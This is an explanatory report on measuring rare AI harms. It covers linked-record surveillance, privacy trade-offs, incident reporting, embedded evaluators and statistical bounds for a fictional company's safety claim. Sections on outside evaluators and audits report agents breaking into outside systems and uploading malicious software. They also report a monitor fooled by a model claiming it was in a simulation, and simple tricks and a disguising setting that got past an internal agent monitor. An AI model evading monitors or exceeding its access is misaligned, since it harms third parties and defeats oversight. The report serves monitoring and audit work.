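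The second model is the FDA's Sentinel. Congress asked the agency to gain access to the records of 100 million patients by 2012, and it did. Insurers and hospitals keep their own data. The FDA sends them all the same program, which they run on their own computers, and they usually send back only totals. Gailmard and colleagues note that Sentinel began with narrowly focused criteria and expanded as it matured.

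Passive reports were misleading in one of Sentinel's early cases. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Researchers used Sentinel's pilot system to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, and found that the warfarin group had about twice the rate of bleeding in the gut or brain. There were probably so many reports about dabigatran because it was new and doctors were watching for bleeds. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients, which adjusted better for differences between the groups, found less bleeding in the brain on dabigatran but more in the gut. Linked records let the FDA make a comparison it could not have made from reports alone, but the first result still needed correcting.

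A similar system for AI would link a developer's records to those of a health insurer, for users who agree. It would need to be large. Suppose 100,000 people join, 2,000 of them take warfarin, and 60 of those would have a serious bleed in a normal year. If bad advice raised that number by a tenth, it would cause six extra bleeds, but chance commonly moves the total by about eight either way. With 2 million members, the same rise would add 120 bleeds to an expected 1,200, while chance would typically move the total by only about 35.

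The comparison group is as important as the sample size. People who ask a chatbot about their medicines may be sicker or more careful than those who don't. Researchers could remove much of that difference by comparing users who received a wrong answer with users who asked the same question and received a right one.

### What privacy protection costs the evidence

A record linking someone's chats to their hospital visits is extremely sensitive. Rao and colleagues found no settled method for monitoring AI systems without invading users' privacy, and they cite a source that describes the problem as a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Three kinds of safeguard handle this trade-off differently.

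| Safeguard | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Approved researchers study the records on a locked-down system, and staff check everything they take out | Other experts can't examine the evidence, and the record holder may decide who gets in |
| Consent panel | Volunteers let researchers follow their use and its outcomes | Everyone who refuses, probably including most people who misuse the system |
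| Aggregate queries | Record holders run the analysis themselves and release only totals | The details of each case, and groups too small to publish |

Secure enclaves are an old idea. Charnock and colleagues note that in American patent lawsuits, experts inspect a company's source code on secured computers, make no copies and have every visit logged. An enclave preserves the most detail, so it suits investigations of a specific suspicion. But a stolen password or a dishonest researcher could still expose people, and each project needs staff to supervise it.

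Users on a consent panel have agreed to have their conversations studied, but the other people mentioned in those conversations have not. Panel members may also behave better when they know they are being watched, so a lack of incidents among them is weak evidence that other users aren't using AI for fraud or weapons.

Aggregate queries protect people's privacy best in routine use but, like Clio, can hide a rare harm. Suppose ten hospitals each find four suspicious bleeds, and each has a rule against releasing any count below 11. All ten withhold their figures, and the 40 cases go unreported. Software that adds encrypted counts together before anyone sees them could release the total of 40 without revealing any hospital's share. But totals can also expose an individual. Someone who runs one query on all the patients in a town and another on all but one of them can subtract the answers to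 get the missing patient's data. Adding random noise to each answer prevents this, but noise of about ten either way makes it impossible to tell three injuries from none.

A reasonable system would use aggregates for routine checks and open an enclave only when a total looks worrying.

### Near misses in confidence

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington in poor weather misunderstood an instruction, and their jet hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

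The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports, which have led to warnings about confusing charts, badly lit runways and similar hazards.

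ASRS can't supply *d* or an accident rate, because people choose whether to report. An AI version would have the same limit, but it would reveal harms and weaknesses that nobody thought to list in step 1.

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, since people won't report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes, and note that the aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. For AI, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, based on a discussion among 36 experts, recommends voluntary channels for near misses. It also recommends voiding nondisclosure agreements when they are used to stop people reporting hazards to the authorities. Without that rule, such an agreement would still stop the bank engineer from reporting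 an agent's misbehaviour.

Gailmard and colleagues have the most developed proposal for reporting AI incidents. They compared 11 reporting systems, ten of them from medicine, transport, cybersecurity and data protection, and, like CSET, recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users and businesses. Honest reporters would get some legal protection. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, so a report of a fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that this need not require massive new spending.

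It would be a sensible start and would give the hospital that treated the man on warfarin somewhere to send a report. But it is passive surveillance by its designers' definition, and they acknowledge that it depends on reporters recognising an event. The voluntary reports would mainly help investigators decide what to search for.

### Outsiders with access

A developer that designs the audit, plants the cases and publishes the score is evaluating its own work. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They are common in other industries, where bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and meat inspectors all work on site.

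Charnock and colleagues report that the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting disguised an agent's traffic, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. The system also missed all calls from subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. Simple tricks reliably got past the monitor, even when its instructions included warnings about them. An outsider without access to Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have found the flaw involving the setting.

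The second was the investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research. It was planned for two days on site but took six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The heads of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims for evaluators to test, starting with the claims that monitors run in every internal setting, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that they can be trusted. Testing the last claim is urgent because, as METR's president told Congress in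 October, companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch the models they test.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and say whether the removals affected its conclusions. They also mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before publication. An assessor should ask about this, because withdrawals can make the published record look better than the full results. If four of ten assessments found serious faults and the developers withdrew from three of those, the public would see seven assessments, six of them without serious faults.

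Evaluators' independence is also a difficulty. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, and AI evaluators could accept a similar rule.

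US government guidance also favours outside scrutiny. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published jointly by NIST, NSA and CISA in October, lists ten voluntary practices, including validating monitors, keeping evidence, working with independent auditors and opening a channel for reports from affected outsiders. The hotel whose booking site an agent had overloaded could use such a channel to write to the developer, if it knew which developer to contact.

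However, both assessments concerned agents that developers test or use internally, and the federal practices mainly cover training and testing. Neither would have found a wrong answer about ibuprofen. Outsiders with the same kind of access could work inside an enclave to select the random audit sample and insert the test cases into customers' traffic, but that would require a new agreement about whose conversations they may see.

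### Deciding in advance what would count against safety

A surveillance plan is much more convincing if some possible result would make its owner admit a problem. The plan should therefore state the threshold, the date of the analysis and what happens next. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that it is often unclear what to do once monitoring detects something odd.

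Suppose a developer claims that a certain harm occurs at most once per million conversations. If the true rate were exactly that, the audit of 3 million conversations at 80 percent sensitivity would find 2.4 cases on average, and six or more only about 4 percent of the time. The developer could therefore agree beforehand that six or more confirmed cases refute the claim. The table shows how well this rule works.

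| True rate per million | Cases the audit would find on average | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 5 | 12 | 98% |

The audit would almost certainly detect a rate five times higher than the developer claimed, but would usually miss one twice as high. A larger sample would fix this but cost more. Finding one to five cases would neither refute nor establish the claim, and the plan should specify this in advance so that nobody later calls three cases a success.

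Repeated checks need a stricter threshold. If the developer ran this audit every month and the true rate stayed at one per million, it would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink face the same problem because they examine new data as it arrives. They use sequential tests, which set the threshold high enough to allow for all the planned checks.

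The plan also needs a rule for when the surveillance has failed. For example, the developer could agree that an audit doesn't count if reviewers find fewer than half of that month's planted cases, or if more than 5 percent of the sampled records are missing. The developer would then record that month as having no data, even if no harm was detected.

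## One claim judged from start to finish

A fictional company states, "In one year our assistant handled 2 billion conversations and 50 million agent runs, with no serious harm known." The detection probabilities below are guesses, though real cases suggest how high or low some of them could be.

"Serious harm" is too broad to judge as a whole, so an assessor would first choose specific harms. This example uses a disaster that makes the news, an agent that enters an outside organisation's computers without permission, and a user who becomes seriously ill because of months of conversations. For each, the 3/*d* rule gives an upper limit on the number of events, with 95 percent confidence.

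### A disaster that makes the news

If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, staff and patients would notice within minutes and investigators would look for the cause, so let *d* be 0.95. A year with no known shutdowns then rules out an average of more than about 3.2 of them a year.

A year without a known case is almost useless as evidence against a rarer disaster. If the assistant caused one every ten years on average, 91 percent of years would pass without a known case. Someone who initially thought that rate and zero risk equally likely would be only 52 percent confident of zero risk after one such year. Ruling out that rate would take about 32 years without a known case, and the company would have replaced the assistant many times by then.

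A *d* of 0.95 may be too high for places with few reporters or officials. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used overlapping lists to estimate the number of undocumented deaths at sea. The records contained an estimated 62 to 81 percent of the deaths but only 53 to 72 percent of the fatal incidents, so larger incidents were more likely to be recorded. Even so, the missing incidents killed roughly ten people each. But lowering *d* to 0.53 raises the limit only from 3.2 to 5.7 disasters a year, so the conclusion about this harm doesn't depend much on the guessed value of *d*.

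### Agents on other people's computers

A break-in at a small firm may leave nothing that anyone notices. The record here is the company's own statement, so no database has to capture the incident. Assume also that the company would count any break-in as serious. That leaves four stages of the reporting funnel:

| Stage | What has to happen | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The victim or the company's monitoring notices something | 0.5 |
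| Attribution | Somebody works out that the assistant did it | 0.4 |
| Recording | Somebody writes up the incident and keeps the evidence | 0.3 |
| Disclosure | The write-up reaches whoever drafts the statement, and the company mentions it | 0.5 |

Multiplying these gives a *d* of 0.03, so there could have been about 100 break-ins, or one in every 500,000 runs. If there had been 20, the company would have had a 54 percent chance of not knowing about any of them.

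The guess for detection looks fair or even generous, since neither of the victims that Anthropic first contacted in July had noticed the break-ins by its models. A developer's monitoring may do better, but it can also fail. Anthropic later tested a monitor on the transcript in which a model uploaded a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

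A problem can go unrecorded even after it has been detected. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated customers to study a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those conversations failed the automatic quality check. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's notes. People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments, but its reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms.

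### Which guesses matter most

Because *d* is a product, halving any stage doubles the number of possible break-ins. Some of the guesses could be further off than others. The next table changes one stage at a time, holding the other three fixed.

| Stage | Guess | Plausible range | Break-ins still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 500 to 63 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.8 | 267 to 50 |
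| Recording | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 600 to 38 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.9 | 2,500 to 56 |

Disclosure has the largest effect. Its low value comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who found that companies reported fewer than 2 percent of AI incidents in their securities filings. That figure is probably too pessimistic here, since a company could mention a break-in elsewhere. Disclosure is also the easiest stage to settle, because the company could let an auditor read its incident file. If the auditor confirmed that the company had left nothing out, the limit would fall to 50.

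Recording is the best stage to improve because it has the lowest starting value. Raising it to 0.8 would cut the limit to 38, even if the company got no better at detecting break-ins.

If all four stages were at the bottom of their ranges, 200,000 break-ins would be possible, and if all were at the top, about 7 would be. The figure of 100 therefore deserves little trust until the company replaces some guesses with measurements.

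### Harm that builds up over months

For slow harm to users, suppose that 2 percent of cases reach the company once they become visible. A rate this low is plausible. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a study in Hyderabad, India, where the police learned of only 2.3 percent of non-fatal road injuries among outpatients. Those people knew exactly what had hurt them and when, while someone whose delusions have grown over a year of nightly chats may not.

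Many cases will not be visible yet. If use has tripled every year and the harm takes two years to surface on average, 31 percent of cases have surfaced so far. That makes *d* equal to 0.02 × 0.31, or 0.0062, so all the assistant's use to date could have caused up to about 480 cases. If the company has replaced its model and only the past year's conversations count, about 18 percent of cases have surfaced and the limit rises to about 840.

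| Change to the assumptions | Cases still possible |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| 10 percent of visible cases reach the company | 97 |
| 5 percent of visible cases reach the company | 190 |
| Mean latency of six months | 230 |
| Mean latency of five years | 1,000 |

The 5 and 10 percent figures are an old estimate of the share of adverse drug reactions that get reported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites the estimate but says the true extent of under-reporting is unknown. A chatbot company should not assume that as large a share of its own incidents gets reported. It could measure both the reporting share and the latency by following users who agree to it, though measuring the latency would take years.

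### A random audit of a million runs

Now suppose the company draws 1 million of its 50 million agent runs at random. A model reads the whole sample, staff check everything it flags, and they find no break-ins. In tests with planted break-ins, the whole process caught 60 percent of them.

The audit's *d* is the 2 percent of runs it covers multiplied by 0.6, which is 0.012. On its own, the audit gives an upper limit of about 250 break-ins. This is looser than the limit of 100, but an assessor should trust it more because the company knows that it sampled 2 percent of the runs, and it measured the 60 percent, whereas all four factors behind the 100 were guesses. If the audit and the ordinary reporting funnel miss cases independently, combining them lowers the limit to about 70, but the combined limit also depends on those guesses.

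The 60 percent figure is open to challenge because the audit may miss more break-ins in long runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that graded agents' work on websites. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, and overlooking a success is different from overlooking a break-in. Still, the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. If the audit recognised only 18 to 48 percent of break-ins in long runs, between about 310 and 830 could remain undetected.

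Planted cases can also overstate how well a monitor detects faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed an AI judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have seen them. It still flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, because it flagged the original, correct runs just as often. The company should therefore also audit the unaltered version of each planted run. If the audit flagged 60 of 100 planted runs and 20 of the unaltered versions, only 40 percentage points would reflect actual detection, and the limit would rise from 250 to 375.

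The result is still uncertain after people check the flags. When two people read the same 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one marked 15 defects and the other marked 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

The limit of 250 applies to agents acting alone, and the audit is much better at finding agents that act together. A 2 percent sample would include about 14 runs from a group like the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack that Greenblatt (2026) describes, so the audit would almost certainly find the group, provided the reviewing model could detect that kind of attack.

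It also covers only the runs from which the company drew its sample. If a fifth of all runs fell under zero data retention, the same audit would be consistent with up to about 200 break-ins in the other four fifths and any number in the fifth that it couldn't sample. Overlooking a category of traffic, like the unfiltered contractor exchanges that The Next Web reported on, would have the same effect.

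### Getting from 250 to 10

With more random sampling, the company would have to audit about 25 million runs, half the total, to lower the limit to 10 break-ins. A targeted screen could lower it further with far less reading. Suppose software picks out the 2 percent of runs with signs of contact with outside systems, as the first stage of Anthropic's wide scan did. The company would again have a million runs to read. If those runs include 80 percent of break-ins, *d* is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the limit falls to about 6.

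The company needs to test the 80 percent figure with planted cases, because an agent might reach an outside system in a way the software doesn't recognise. The screen gives no upper limit on the number of break-ins of that kind, so the company also needs the random audit, which gives a limit of 250.

Ameur and colleagues describe a way to combine them, in which every run has a known chance of being audited that is higher for suspicious runs but never zero. If an audit finds a harmful run that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, that run counts as 100 harmful runs in the estimate. In their partly simulated comparison of four agents, random audits gave estimates of agents' success rates that were off by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Correcting every agent's score with the same fixed error rate for the judge left an average error of up to 24.5 points.

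### Wording the company could defend

Suppose the company has carried out the random audit but not the targeted screen. It could replace its one sentence with a separate statement for each harm:

| | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "In one year our assistant handled 2 billion conversations and 50 million agent runs, with no serious harm known." |
| Disaster that makes the news | "We know of no disaster involving our assistant this year, and we would almost certainly have heard of one. One clean year rules out an average of more than about three a year, but not one every ten years." |
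| Agents on outside systems | "We audited a random million of our 50 million agent runs and found no unauthorised access to outside systems. The audit catches about 60 percent of planted cases, so up to about 250 real ones could have occurred. It may miss kinds of break-in that we did not plant." |
| Slow harm to users | "Nobody has reported a serious harm of this kind to us, but we would expect to hear of very few, and most would not have surfaced yet. By a rough guess, up to about 480 users could be affected. We have not measured the number." |
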